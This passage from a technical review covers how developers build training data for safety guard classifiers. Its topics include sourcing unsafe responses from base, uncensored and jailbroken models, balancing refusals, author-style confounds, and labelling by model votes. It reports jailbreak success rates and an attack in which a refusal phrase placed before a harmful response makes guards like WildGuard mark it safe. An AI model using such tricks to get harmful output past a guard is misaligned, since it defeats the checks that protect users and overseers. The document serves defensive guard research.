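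*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) measured the effect of a related method, which adds regular passages of reflection on safety to the pretraining text. On a jailbreak test, an ordinary base model gave harmful completions 9.89% of the time. Two versions of the method cut this to 2.92% and 1.01%. At those rates, getting one unsafe response takes about 10 samples from the ordinary model, and 34 or 99 from the others. The tests are too different for a close comparison, but the two safer base models don't seem to give unsafe responses any more often than the chat models that Mishra and colleagues tested.

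Even the ordinary model's 9.89% is far below the 75% and 88% that Messenger found for base models. The models and prompts were different, and counting responses with harmful content will give a lower figure than counting responses without a refusal.

### Helpful-only models

A developer can ask a helpful-only model for an answer with a given category, language or length. A base model gives less control because it only continues the text it receives.

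Sharma and colleagues used the same helpful-only model to write queries and both harmful and harmless responses to them. They filtered out stray refusals, which matters because a refusal labeled "harmful" would train the guard to flag refusals. They don't report how many they removed.

Another advantage of using one model for both safe and unsafe text is that writing style is less predictive of the label than it would be with separate sources.

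The main drawback of using a helpful-only model is that most guard developers don't have one, because they don't train large models. Anthropic trains its own models and can keep a helpful-only version in-house. A capable helpful-only model is also dangerous, since it would answer harmful requests for anyone who obtained it.

Developers outside the large companies can use public models that someone else has modified to stop them refusing requests. Messenger cites a survey by Sokhansanj that counted 8,608 collections of such models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The modified models complied with 74–80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. At those rates, a developer needs on average 1.25 to 1.35 samples to get one answer that complies, down from about 5.3.

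Several recent guard projects have used uncensored models. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 1,000 existing safety examples as longer conversations and as records of AI agents at work. It used an uncensored model to avoid refusals, especially for the agent records. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese-language guard, used one to write harmful prompts because other models refused too often.

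However, it is unclear how these models were made. Messenger examined two models whose makers said they had removed refusals with the same technique, and found that the procedures were different. A third model complied with nearly every request, but its maker hadn't published how they trained it. A developer who uses such a model can't be sure what else changed along with the refusals.

A model that no longer refuses may still give weak answers. One commenter under *Base LLMs refuse too*, who tests models for dangerous capabilities, reported that getting past a refusal often produced a worse answer than further training did. The commenter had seen this mainly with extreme requests, such as those about weapons of mass destruction, and had no figures. If the pattern is real, it affects the subjects where a guard most needs realistic examples, because a guard trained on vague or incorrect answers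 about weapons could miss a competent one.

The data creates a risk, whichever model writes it. Pham and colleagues warn that their examples contain harmful instructions and recommend clear documentation and, where needed, access controls. A large set of unsafe responses is useful to other guard developers, but someone could also use it to train a model to comply with harmful requests.

### Matched refusals and compliances in WildGuard

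Rao and colleagues sent each synthetic prompt to eight models, five of them ordinary chat models and three of them fine-tuned open models whose usual refusals had been removed. They asked for both a refusal and a compliant answer. GPT-4 then labelled the responses and moved any that didn't match the request to the right group.

Because of that last step, if a chat model refuses when asked to comply, its answer can still serve as an example of a refusal. The formula N/p counts such an answer as waste, but a developer who needs both refusals and compliant answers can keep it. This helps only until the developer has enough refusals, which safety-trained models produce very easily.

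The final selection had 17,821 prompts, 10,551 harmful and 7,270 harmless. Each had one refusal and one compliant answer, making 35,642 prompt-answer pairs. Because every prompt appears with both kinds of answer, the guard can't predict a refusal from the prompt alone or treat every answer to a harmful prompt as harmful. This resembles using similar safe and unsafe prompts, except that the prompt stays the same and the answer changes.

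The harmless prompts matter too. A compliant answer to a harmless prompt is normally safe, so the guard can't treat compliance itself as harmful.

Even when the prompts are matched, a guard can learn a shortcut from the responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that WildGuard's data has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, and that all 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data can learn to treat any answer with refusal wording as safe, whatever else the answer contains.

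To test for this, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three such phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful on 37.7% of the harmful responses in its test set. Three neutral sentences did so on only 0.7%.

They link the problem to the common practice of getting safe answers from safety-trained models and harmful ones from models without safety training. But a split between sources doesn't always lead to it. AEGIS2.0 has the same kind of split, since Mistral wrote the original responses and a safety-trained Gemma model wrote the added refusals. Yet adding the phrases to harmful responses changed the verdicts of two guards trained on AEGIS2.0 or data derived from it only about 5% of the time, close to the rate for neutral sentences. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety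 of safe answers in AEGIS2.0, many of which explain a danger or offer other help instead of just declining.

*SentGuard* (2026), which checks responses sentence by sentence, also collected safe and unsafe answers to the same queries. The answers include refusals, general safety explanations, ambiguous replies and unsafe help. This range gives the guard examples between flat refusal and full compliance, where the right label depends on the content of the response.

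### Ordinary chat models and human writers

Some chat models comply with unsafe prompts often enough to supply the responses on their own. *ExpGuard* (2026), a guard for specialised subjects, took its compliant responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, the chat version of the base model that Ghosh and colleagues used. The developers say this chat model has had some safety training but, like other early chat models, complies more readily than newer ones. An old chat model is easier to direct than a base model and needs no modification, but its knowledge is out of date and its answers may be noticeably worse than those of the model the guard will protect.

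Newer chat models also produce unsafe answers when a jailbreak succeeds. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, a model without its guards refused 14% of jailbreak attempts. In a test by Rao and colleagues, attacks on an unguarded model succeeded 79.8% of the time. At that rate, it takes about 1.25 samples to get one unsafe response from a jailbroken chat model, which is as few as for many models with their refusals removed. The responses also come from the kind of model that a guard has to check in practice.

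However, the high rates come from collections of attacks designed to work, and a developer would first need such a collection. The attacks may also leave traces in the answers, such as an odd format or a fictional frame. A guard trained mostly on these answers could learn those traces and miss harmful answers in plain prose.

People can also write unsafe responses. A skilled writer can produce a borderline case on request, without a model's stylistic habits or refusals. But writing is slower than labelling, and for dangerous subjects the writer needs expert knowledge and has to write out real instructions. People also don't naturally write like chatbots, so the guard might learn to tell human writing from machine writing instead of unsafe responses from safe ones.

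The AEGIS2.0 annotators only had to read and label unsafe material, but they were still volunteers who signed a notice about its content and had regular meetings to check that they were comfortable continuing. Asking people to write unsafe responses would require at least the same care. Qwen includes human-written responses in its data but doesn't report how many or whether they were unsafe, so there is little evidence on how well having people write unsafe responses works at scale.

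### Choosing a source by how it behaves

A response guard's training data needs unsafe answers, which can come from any model that complies with harmful prompts. Base models are a reasonable choice for a developer without a helpful-only model, since they are public and often comply. But a helpful-only model gives more control, and some chat models comply as often as base models do.

Whether a model has had safety training is also a poor guide to how often it complies with harmful requests, because ordinary fine-tuning can change that rate. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models made by fine-tuning safety-trained models on harmless data, as a company might do for a customer. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, although the fine-tuning was not intended to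 remove refusals.

It makes sense to measure how often a candidate model complies with harmful requests before generating a large dataset with it. Twenty requests are too few, but with 200, a measured rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The developer would also need separate figures for each category of the safety policy, since a model could comply with nearly every request about fraud and refuse nearly every one about self-harm. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because only unsafe ones count towards the yield.

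## Adding refusals and reasoning traces, and the mismatch with deployed models

A model that readily answers harmful requests produces many unsafe responses but few refusals. This leaves the opposite gap in the training data, because a guard protecting a safety-trained model will mostly classify refusals and other safe answers to harmful prompts, as the experiment by Mishra and colleagues showed. A guard trained on few such answers may learn that any response to a harmful prompt is unsafe.

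Good refusals often include something useful, which the user won't see if a guard flags the refusal and blocks it. For example, if someone asks about self-harm, the model may decline and give a helpline number. Flagging refusals as harmful would also make the protected model look more dangerous than it is.

### Refusals from a second model

The AEGIS2.0 dataset had this gap because its base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had complied with so many harmful requests. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had a safety-trained model, Google's Gemma-2-27B, write 5,200 refusals. Their instructions let Gemma avoid a harmful request by declining outright, offering other help, explaining the consequences, teaching something relevant, or moving to a safer topic. These replies make up 30% of the 17,368 prompt-response pairs in the finished dataset. They were all automatically labeled "safe", so any unsafe reply among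 them is mislabeled.

To see whether the refusals helped, the team trained its guard with and without them, three times each, and averaged the F1 scores:

| Test | With refusals | Without refusals | Effect of adding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, responses | 88.3% | 84.7% | +3.6 |
| WildGuard's test set, responses | 75.7% | 77.1% | −1.4 |
| AEGIS2.0's test set, responses | 86.6% | 87.6% | −1.0 |
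| OpenAI's moderation test, prompts | 77.0% | 75.9% | +1.1 |
| WildGuard's test set, prompts | 82.1% | 83.3% | −1.2 |
| AEGIS2.0's test set, prompts | 86.8% | 87.0% | −0.2 |

Adding the refusals raised the response score on XSTest but slightly lowered it on the other two test sets, including AEGIS2.0's own. The average across all six scores rose by less than 0.2 points. On the four tests from outside the AEGIS2.0 dataset, it rose only from 80.3% to 80.8%, though Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement important.

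These differences reflect a handful of responses. The XSTest set has 446 responses, 78 of them harmful, so the 3.6-point gain amounts to about seven fewer mistakes. Scores also varied between runs. Without the refusals, the standard deviation was 1.7 points on XSTest and 1.0 on WildGuard's responses.

The effect of adding the refusals also depended on how the guard's instructions presented the safety policy. The scores in the table come from a guard whose instructions list all the categories. With a shorter list of 12 core categories, adding the refusals raised the XSTest score by 9.7 points and the score on WildGuard's responses by 1.3. With a full description of each core category, the gains were 2.8 and 1.7 points. The XSTest score rose in all three formats, so that gain is probably real. The score on WildGuard's responses fell only when the instructions listed all the categories.

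XSTest is also where a gain is most likely. Its prompts are mostly harmless requests that look dangerous, and models refuse many of them, so a guard that misjudges refusals can make many errors there. The effect may be small elsewhere because the guard began as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that can already recognize refusals. That model scored 79.3% on XSTest's responses before any training on AEGIS2.0.

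Adding safe examples can also make a guard miss more harm. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard that scores a response while the protected model is still writing it. In an early experiment, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding similar unsafe ones. The guard's false alarm rate halved, but its recall fell by 17 points, apparently because it had started to treat whole topics as safe. Clear refusals are less risky to add than borderline answers, but Gemma's refusals also came without unsafe responses from the same model.

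### Answers that warn and then help

Many answers fall between flat refusal and plain compliance. Rao and colleagues trained an early version of their classifier and studied its mistakes. Most of the response types it misclassified were compliant answers with caveats or warnings, so the team had GPT-4 write more of them.

GPT-4 received an example of each kind of response and, in most cases, a harmless prompt that looks dangerous. Sometimes it had to interpret the prompt as harmful, warn against that, and then answer the harmless question. Sometimes it had to add a caveat before helping, or point out that a question about private details doesn't apply to a fictional character. It also wrote refusals of the same prompts, so the guard's training data would include both a hesitant answer and a real refusal for each one.

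Other examples combine several requests, one of them harmful, with an answer that completes the harmless tasks and declines the harmful one. WildGuard's training data has 1,167 compliant answers and 1,167 refusals of these complex kinds, together about 6% of its responses. The team's ablations remove other parts of the data but not these answers, so it is unclear how much they help.

A guard also needs training examples of the reverse case, where an answer starts by refusing and then gives the harmful content anyway. Such examples are rare. WildGuard's data has none among its responses to harmful prompts, and Feng and colleagues found that only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train, the training dataset for the guard GuardReasoner, are labeled "harmful". They also found that more complete refusals mislead the guard more often. Adding a fragment of a refusal to the start of a harmful response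 changed WildGuard's verdict to "unharmful" less than 5% of the time, far less often than adding a full refusal did. Qwen3Guard was less vulnerable, with full refusals changing its verdict about 7% of the time for the smallest model and 3% for the largest.

In Lenin and colleagues' first training set, only 2.2% of unsafe responses had any safe text before the harmful part. To fill this gap, they built a second set with unsafe responses that often begin with a refusal, a caveat or a general overview. In 51.2% of these responses, safe text comes before the harmful part.

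### Reasoning traces

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces are long and informal, and a model may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it. If a guard is trained only on finished answers, its training data contains little text like this.

Qwen therefore collected traces for Qwen3Guard's training data from several openly available reasoning models: its own QwQ and Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1, and smaller models trained on DeepSeek's output. Qwen also used Qwen3Guard to train a chat model, and one version of the reward required the guard to rate both the trace and the final answer as safe.

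To test this ability, Qwen gave prompts from BeaverTails' test set to reasoning models and had people label the resulting traces and answers. The guards' F1 scores on this benchmark, called "Think", were:

| Guard | F1 on Think |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4B and 8B | 84.0% each |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 83.6% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 81.1% |
| NemoGuard, 8B, trained on AEGIS2.0 | 77.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 72.0% |
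| WildGuard, 7B | 71.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 59.3% |

Qwen3Guard's scores here count "controversial" responses as unsafe. Its lead of nearly 13 points over WildGuard suggests that the traces helped, but Qwen never tested that directly. Its ablations cover the controversial label and a later relabelling step.

In those ablations, the 4B guard scored 77.1% without the controversial label, four points below PolyGuard. Adding the label raised its score to 82.5%, and relabelling raised it to 84.0%. The training data for the 77.1% version probably already included the traces. If so, the traces alone can't explain why Qwen3Guard came first.

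Qwen also doesn't name the reasoning models used to build the benchmark. If some of them supplied training data, Qwen3Guard had an advantage because it was trained on text from the same models.

### Recognising the author instead of the harm

Adding new sources of text creates another problem, which statisticians call a confound. If unsafe responses come from one model and safe responses from another, writing style and harm vary together, so the data can't show which one determines the label. A guard can then learn to recognise a model's style instead of the harm.

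Suppose a base model writes 99% of the unsafe training responses and a chat model writes 99% of the safe ones, with equal numbers of each. The base model rambles, while the chat model writes tidy paragraphs. The guard has two clues, which for simplicity are independent once the label is known:

- Dangerous-looking content appears in 90% of unsafe responses and 10% of safe ones, so it makes "unsafe" 9 times as likely.
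- The chat model's style appears in 1% of unsafe responses and 99% of safe ones, so it makes "unsafe" 99 times less likely.

The guard then goes to work protecting a chat model with the same tidy style. One day this model writes a harmful answer. The guard combines the clues:

odds of unsafe = 9 × 1/99 = 1/11

This is a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8%, so the guard lets the answer through even though it detected the dangerous content. A test set from the original two models would not reveal the problem, because style predicts the correct label in that set 99% of the time.

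Changing who writes the training data changes the guard's estimate for that same harmful answer:

| Chat model's share of unsafe examples | Chat model's share of safe examples | Guard's estimate that the answer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% | 15% |
| 20% | 80% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

The second row shows the easiest change, having the base model write half of the safe examples. This barely helps, because the training data still contains almost no unsafe text in the chat model's style. Such text is the hardest to get, but the data doesn't need to be perfectly balanced. In this example, the guard classifies correctly once the chat model writes a fifth of the unsafe responses.

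AEGIS2.0 resembles the second row. Mistral wrote both safe and unsafe responses, but Gemma wrote only safe ones, so a guard could learn that text in Gemma's style is always safe. Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on this data were resistant to added refusal phrases, but the guards could still be recognizing which model wrote each response, because the rest of the response kept that model's style.

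WildGuard's complex answers have a smaller version of the same problem. For prompts with several requests, GPT-4 wrote the refusals and the harmless compliant answers. Rao and colleagues used other models for the harmful compliant answers because GPT-4 tended to refuse to write them.

### Training on another model's text

Researchers call training data "on-policy" if it comes from the model the guard will check, and "off-policy" if it comes from a different one. Most unsafe responses in guard training sets are off-policy because deployed models rarely give unsafe responses.

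Off-policy responses can differ in quality as well as style. Ghosh and colleagues did not check Mistral's responses for coherence, and one they print, an answer to a question about weapons, opens with doubt about whether the user is joking and then rambles. A current chatbot that complied would probably give a clearer and more competent answer, which a guard trained on rambling ones might miss. The team recommends adding responses from a wider range of models.

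### Separating the author from the label

The most direct remedy is to have the same model write both kinds of response, so that a guard can't tell them apart by which model wrote them. Anthropic did this with its helpful-only model, and Lenin and colleagues made it a rule for their second training set. For each prompt, one model writes a safe and an unsafe response with similar vocabulary and length, and a separate model checks both labels.

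Using several models also helps if each one contributes both safe and unsafe text. Lenin and colleagues built their first training set with refusals and cautious answers from safety-trained models, and harmful answers from models with less safety training. A guard trained on this data can't rely on the habits of a single model, but it might learn the habits that each group shares. WildGuard's team used a better design, asking all eight of its models for both refusals and compliant answers, though the models with their refusals removed probably still supplied more of the harmful answers.

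Mishra and colleagues recorded which of their seven models wrote each response. All seven gave mostly safe answers, so knowing which model wrote a response does little to predict its label, but the data has few harmful examples. Recording the source model is useful in any dataset because developers can then count the safe and unsafe examples from each model.

A developer should also test the guard on responses from models that supplied none of its training data. With seven models, for example, the developer could train on six and test on the seventh, repeating this until each model has been held out once. Mishra and colleagues tested on new prompts but used the same seven models. WildGuard's test set and the XSTest responses come from the same group of models as WildGuard's training data.

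BeaverTails is a better check for WildGuard because all its answers, safe and unsafe, came from Alpaca-7B, which isn't one of WildGuard's eight models. Recognising which model wrote an answer therefore doesn't help WildGuard classify it. WildGuard scored 84.4% on BeaverTails, compared with about 73% for a guard that flags everything, so its classifications must depend to some extent on content. But Alpaca is a weak model from 2023, and the test doesn't show whether WildGuard would miss harmful text in the style of the models that wrote the refusals in its training data.

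Lenin and colleagues provide the closest evidence of author recognition in a guard. They built 332 test pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. A guard gets a pair right if it flags only the unsafe response. Their first guard got 13.9% of the pairs right and usually flagged both responses or neither. It never flagged only the safe one, which suggests it was mostly judging the prompt.

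They then trained it on paired responses, but in this early version the safe and unsafe responses came from different models. Accuracy on the test pairs rose to 88%, while the average F1 on six public tests rose by only 0.16 points. The team attributes part of this gap to author recognition. That is plausible, since a guard that had learned to tell which model wrote a response could do well on similar pairs without improving on other tests. But the test pairs came from the same process as the team's corrective data, which would raise the guard's score on them anyway.

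The released guard, trained on pairs with a single author, scored an average of 83.6% on the six public tests, compared with 72.8% for the first guard. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one author either, because the team also averaged the weights of the old and new guards and designed the new data partly around the first guard's mistakes on the same tests.

A controlled experiment would train two guards on the same prompts, with the same numbers of safe and unsafe responses. For one guard, each model would write both safe and unsafe responses. For the other, the safe and unsafe responses would come from different models. Both guards would then be tested on responses from models that neither had seen. No such experiment on guard models was found, so the size of the effect is unknown.

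## Labelling by a vote of models

Synthetic prompts have only provisional safety labels, and base-model responses have none. To label both, developers have several labeller models judge each example and combine the answers in a vote, instead of paying people to read them all.

The developer first writes instructions that explain the safety policy and the answer format to the labellers. Each labeller then judges the example without seeing the others' answers. A rule combines the answers into one label, and the developer tunes that rule on a small set of human-labelled examples.

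Qwen followed this procedure for Qwen3Guard and reports that the resulting labels had an F1 above 90% against its human labels. The labellers were all Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B. Qwen doesn't say how many models voted, or how many had to agree before an example counted as unsafe.

The number of votes needed makes a large difference. Suppose there are three labellers, each of which catches 90% of unsafe examples and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

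| Votes needed for "unsafe" | Unsafe examples caught | Safe examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Two | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

If half the examples are unsafe, requiring one vote to label an example unsafe gives an F1 of 88%, requiring two gives 97%, and requiring three gives 84%, so a simple majority is best. But if the labellers are overcautious, and each catches 98% of unsafe examples but wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, a majority gives an F1 of 90%, while requiring all three votes gives 96%. The developer can't tell which kind of labeller they have without some examples whose correct labels they know, so the procedure still needs people.

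### Four ways to combine the answers

Qwen tuned its vote only for the safety level. For the harm category and for whether a response is a refusal, it used the models' most common answer.

Ghosh and colleagues used model votes more narrowly, to label some of the responses in the AEGIS2.0 dataset, where people had already labelled whole conversations. If people had judged a conversation safe, its response was labelled safe without a vote. If they had judged it unsafe, the fault might have been in the request alone, so Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B each judged the response, and two votes out of three decided its label. Because the models voted only on conversations marked unsafe, they couldn't flag an unsafe response in a conversation that people had marked safe.

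The team kept every category that any of the three models listed. If one model lists violence and another lists violence and threats, the response gets both. Under Qwen's rule, it would get only violence. Keeping every listed category misses fewer categories but adds more false ones. If three labellers each independently add a particular category by mistake 5% of the time, the combined list wrongly includes it 14% of the time.

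Apple's pipeline, described in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, uses a vote to check existing labels. For each prompt, several models give a verdict, a confidence level and the kinds of harm they find. Apple drops the prompt if the majority contradicts its label with enough confidence. It also drops a prompt labelled with some kind of harm if the models don't find that harm, whatever their confidence. The pipeline is therefore more likely to drop a doubtful unsafe prompt than a doubtful safe one.

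Dropping disputed examples keeps many wrong labels out of the training data. It also removes many of the borderline cases, which are the hardest for a guard to classify. Apple doesn't report how many prompts the vote removed, and it didn't test the effect of the vote separately from its other cleaning methods.

Liu, Miao and colleagues at Ant Group (2026), in *DT-Guard*, kept many of the disputed examples and gave them a separate label, "borderline". They collected about 1.92 million labelled examples from existing datasets, whose rules often conflict. A single model, GLM-5.1, then relabelled each example. It wrote out its reasoning and named the user's intent and the category of harm before choosing "safe", "unsafe" or "borderline".

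The team kept each example whose new label matched the original. GLM-5.1 judged each of the others three more times. If all three runs agreed on a new label, human experts either confirmed the change or removed the example. If the runs disagreed, the team labelled the example "borderline". About 1.12 million examples, or 58%, remained after this process. After balancing, the final training set had 811,897 examples, 5.5% of them borderline.

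Sending only the disputed examples to experts is a sensible way to limit costs. But three runs of one model measure how consistent the model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. If GLM-5.1 and the original dataset make the same mistake, the example enters the training set without expert review.

| Project | Who votes | What the vote is for | What happens to disputed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
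| Qwen | Several Qwen models | Giving each example a label | The tuned vote decides |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Three models from two companies | Labelling responses in conversations that people judged unsafe | The majority decides |
| Apple | Several models | Checking an existing label | Apple drops the example, under the rules above |
| Liu and colleagues | One model, run three more times | Checking an existing label that the model has already contradicted | Experts check unanimous changes, and split votes become "borderline" |

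### What the jury added to AEGIS2.0

Ghosh and colleagues trained a version of their guard without the jury's labels, giving each response the label of its whole conversation instead. F1 fell from 75.3% to 51.1% on WildGuard's test responses and from 78.9% to 52.1% on XSTest's responses. The scores on prompts changed by less than three points.

The test was one step in a nested ablation, in which the team removed parts of its method one after another. The guard that scored 75.3% and 78.9% already lacked the added refusals and the finer harm categories in its instructions. A second table in the paper implies that the guard without jury labels still had those categories. If so, the fair baselines would be 77.1% and 84.7%, and the drops would be larger, but the loss is at least 24 points either way.

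The drop probably comes from refusals of harmful requests, which inherited the "unsafe" label given to the whole conversation. Ghosh and colleagues describe the result as chance performance, which is a little too harsh. The guard had learned something, since flagging every response in XSTest would give an F1 of only about 30%.

The ablation confirms that responses need their own labels, but it is weaker evidence for voting. It compared the jury's labels with labels for whole conversations. The team had no human labels for individual responses to compare with, and it didn't train a guard on a single jury member's labels.

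The closest comparison is a version of the guard trained on response labels from WildGuard alone, which scored 75.8% on WildGuard's test responses and 92.6% on XSTest's. With the jury's labels and apparently the same instructions, the guard scored 77.1% and 84.7%. One specialised labeller therefore did about as well as three general models on WildGuard's test and better on XSTest. But WildGuard has an advantage on both tests because they resemble its training data.

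### Why a vote should help

The argument for voting goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time, and the voters make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than a single voter. Its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

Suppose three labellers are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

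all three right: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

exactly two right: 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243

majority right: 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. In a dataset of 1.19 million examples, the size of Qwen3Guard's, this would reduce the number of wrong labels from 119,000 to about 33,000. A vote of five such labellers would be right 99.1% of the time, and a vote of nine would be right 99.9%.

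Voting makes labels less accurate when each labeller is right less than half the time. If three labellers are each right 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 35% of the time. A labeller with 90% accuracy overall could easily be this bad on one narrow subject, such as slang it doesn't understand or a rule it misreads. Voting would then make the labels on that subject worse, while overall accuracy still looked good.

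### What shared errors do to the result

The independence condition is harder to meet because language models learn from much of the same text and can all mislabel the same difficult examples.

Suppose again that each of three labellers is wrong on 10% of examples, but that all three are wrong together on 6% of them. The majority is always wrong on that 6%. Each labeller makes its remaining mistakes, another 4% of all examples, independently within the other 94%. Its error rate there is 4/94, or about 4.3%. At least two of the three are wrong on about 0.53% of those examples, which is 0.5% of the whole set:

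majority wrong: 6% + 0.5% = 6.5%

Voting reduces the error rate from 10% to 6.5%, compared with 2.8% under the jury theorem, because it removes nearly all of the independent mistakes but none of the shared ones. Adding labellers with the same shared mistakes would barely help, since those mistakes keep the error rate from falling below 6%.

Shared errors are also hard to find because the labellers agree on them. With independent labellers, only about 0.14% of unanimous labels would be wrong. In the example with shared errors, about 6.8% would be wrong, slightly more than among all majority labels. Dropping every disputed example would therefore keep all of the shared errors and make them a slightly larger share of the remaining data.

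### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have a standard way to measure this loss. If a survey covers several people from one street, their answers tend to be similar, so ten neighbours provide less information than ten strangers. The same formula gives the effective number of votes in a jury, meaning the number of independent votes that it is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

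Here k is the number of labellers and r is the average correlation between their errors. To find r, the developer needs examples with known labels. For each labeller, they list a 1 for every example it got wrong and a 0 for every one it got right. They calculate the correlation between each pair of lists and take the average.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of k independent measurements has a variance of v/k, where v is the variance of one measurement. If each pair of measurements has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1) × r. Dividing k by that factor gives the number of independent measurements whose average would have the same variance.

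When r is 0, the jury is worth k votes. When r is 1, every labeller makes the same mistakes, and the jury is worth one vote. The jury can't be worth more than 1/r votes, however many labellers the developer adds.

| Average correlation of errors | 3 labellers | 5 labellers | 9 labellers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
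| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the example where three labellers share 6 points of their 10% error, r is about 0.57 and the jury is equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. This number doesn't directly give the majority's accuracy, because two juries with the same average correlation can differ in accuracy if one has better labellers or a different pattern of overlapping errors.

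### Nine models worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main task was language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 examples from each of three collections. A hundred people had labelled each example, and their most common answer counted as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers.

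Kohli also simulated nine independent models, each with the same pattern of mistakes as one of the real ones:

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Nine independent models (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, language inference | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI, language inference | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI, choosing an explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
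| RewardBench, choosing an answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so a majority vote among any number of models is worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. Five models were worth 1.96. Removing a model made the majority vote more accurate in six of nine cases.

The comparison with the best single model is slightly unfair to the jury, because Kohli picked that model after seeing the results. A developer choosing one labeller in advance might pick a worse one. But a developer with a human-labelled validation set can at least test the candidates first, and the best model beat the jury by more than 2.5 points on two of the four tests.

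Even when all nine models gave the same answer, which happened on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI examples, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such examples. On the examples that all nine models got wrong, about half of the confusions came from wrongly answering "contradiction". In safety labelling, a shared tendency to see danger in certain subjects would similarly skew mistakes in one direction.

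Changing the wording of the instructions, the order of the answers or the randomness of the output had almost no effect on the number of effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it from 2.18 to 1.94. Better labelling instructions may make each labeller more accurate, but these results give little reason to expect them to make the labellers more independent.

Some of the correlation may arise because the questions were hard or had no clear answer. Kohli deliberately included many examples that people disagreed about. But on the 179 MNLI examples where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, which suggests that people also share errors, but fewer than the models do.

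### Can a better formula fix the vote?

A simple majority treats all labellers as equals. The Dawid–Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, tries to work out which labellers to trust without knowing any correct answers. It usually starts with the majority labels and then repeats two steps:

1. Treat the current labels as correct and estimate how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake.
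2. Use those estimates to weight the labellers' votes, and work out new labels.

The steps repeat until the labels stop changing. If one labeller often marks safe text as unsafe, for instance, the method gives its "unsafe" votes less weight.

The method assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, given the correct label. When several labellers share a mistake, their agreement leads the method to rate them as reliable and to treat a labeller that gets the example right as mistaken.

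In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the 72.0% of a simple majority. It made almost no difference on SNLI and RewardBench, and gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI. Weighting each model by its known accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, raised the MNLI score only to 72.2%. Giving more weight to the better labellers can't recover the right answer on an example that every labeller gets wrong.

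### Other measurements of shared errors

The overlap extends beyond nine models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and counted how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, such pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

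Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. This complicates choosing a jury, because replacing weak labellers with strong ones reduces the number of errors but may make the remaining errors more alike.

These percentages can't go into the formula for effective votes. With only two possible labels, two labellers that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. For safe and unsafe labels, the relevant measurement is instead how often the labellers are wrong on the same examples.

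*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested voting with smaller models, of up to 14 billion parameters. The models used a reference answer to judge whether another model had answered a question correctly. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time over 64,824 judgements. The best of the ten possible three-model juries drawn from the top five judges scored 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

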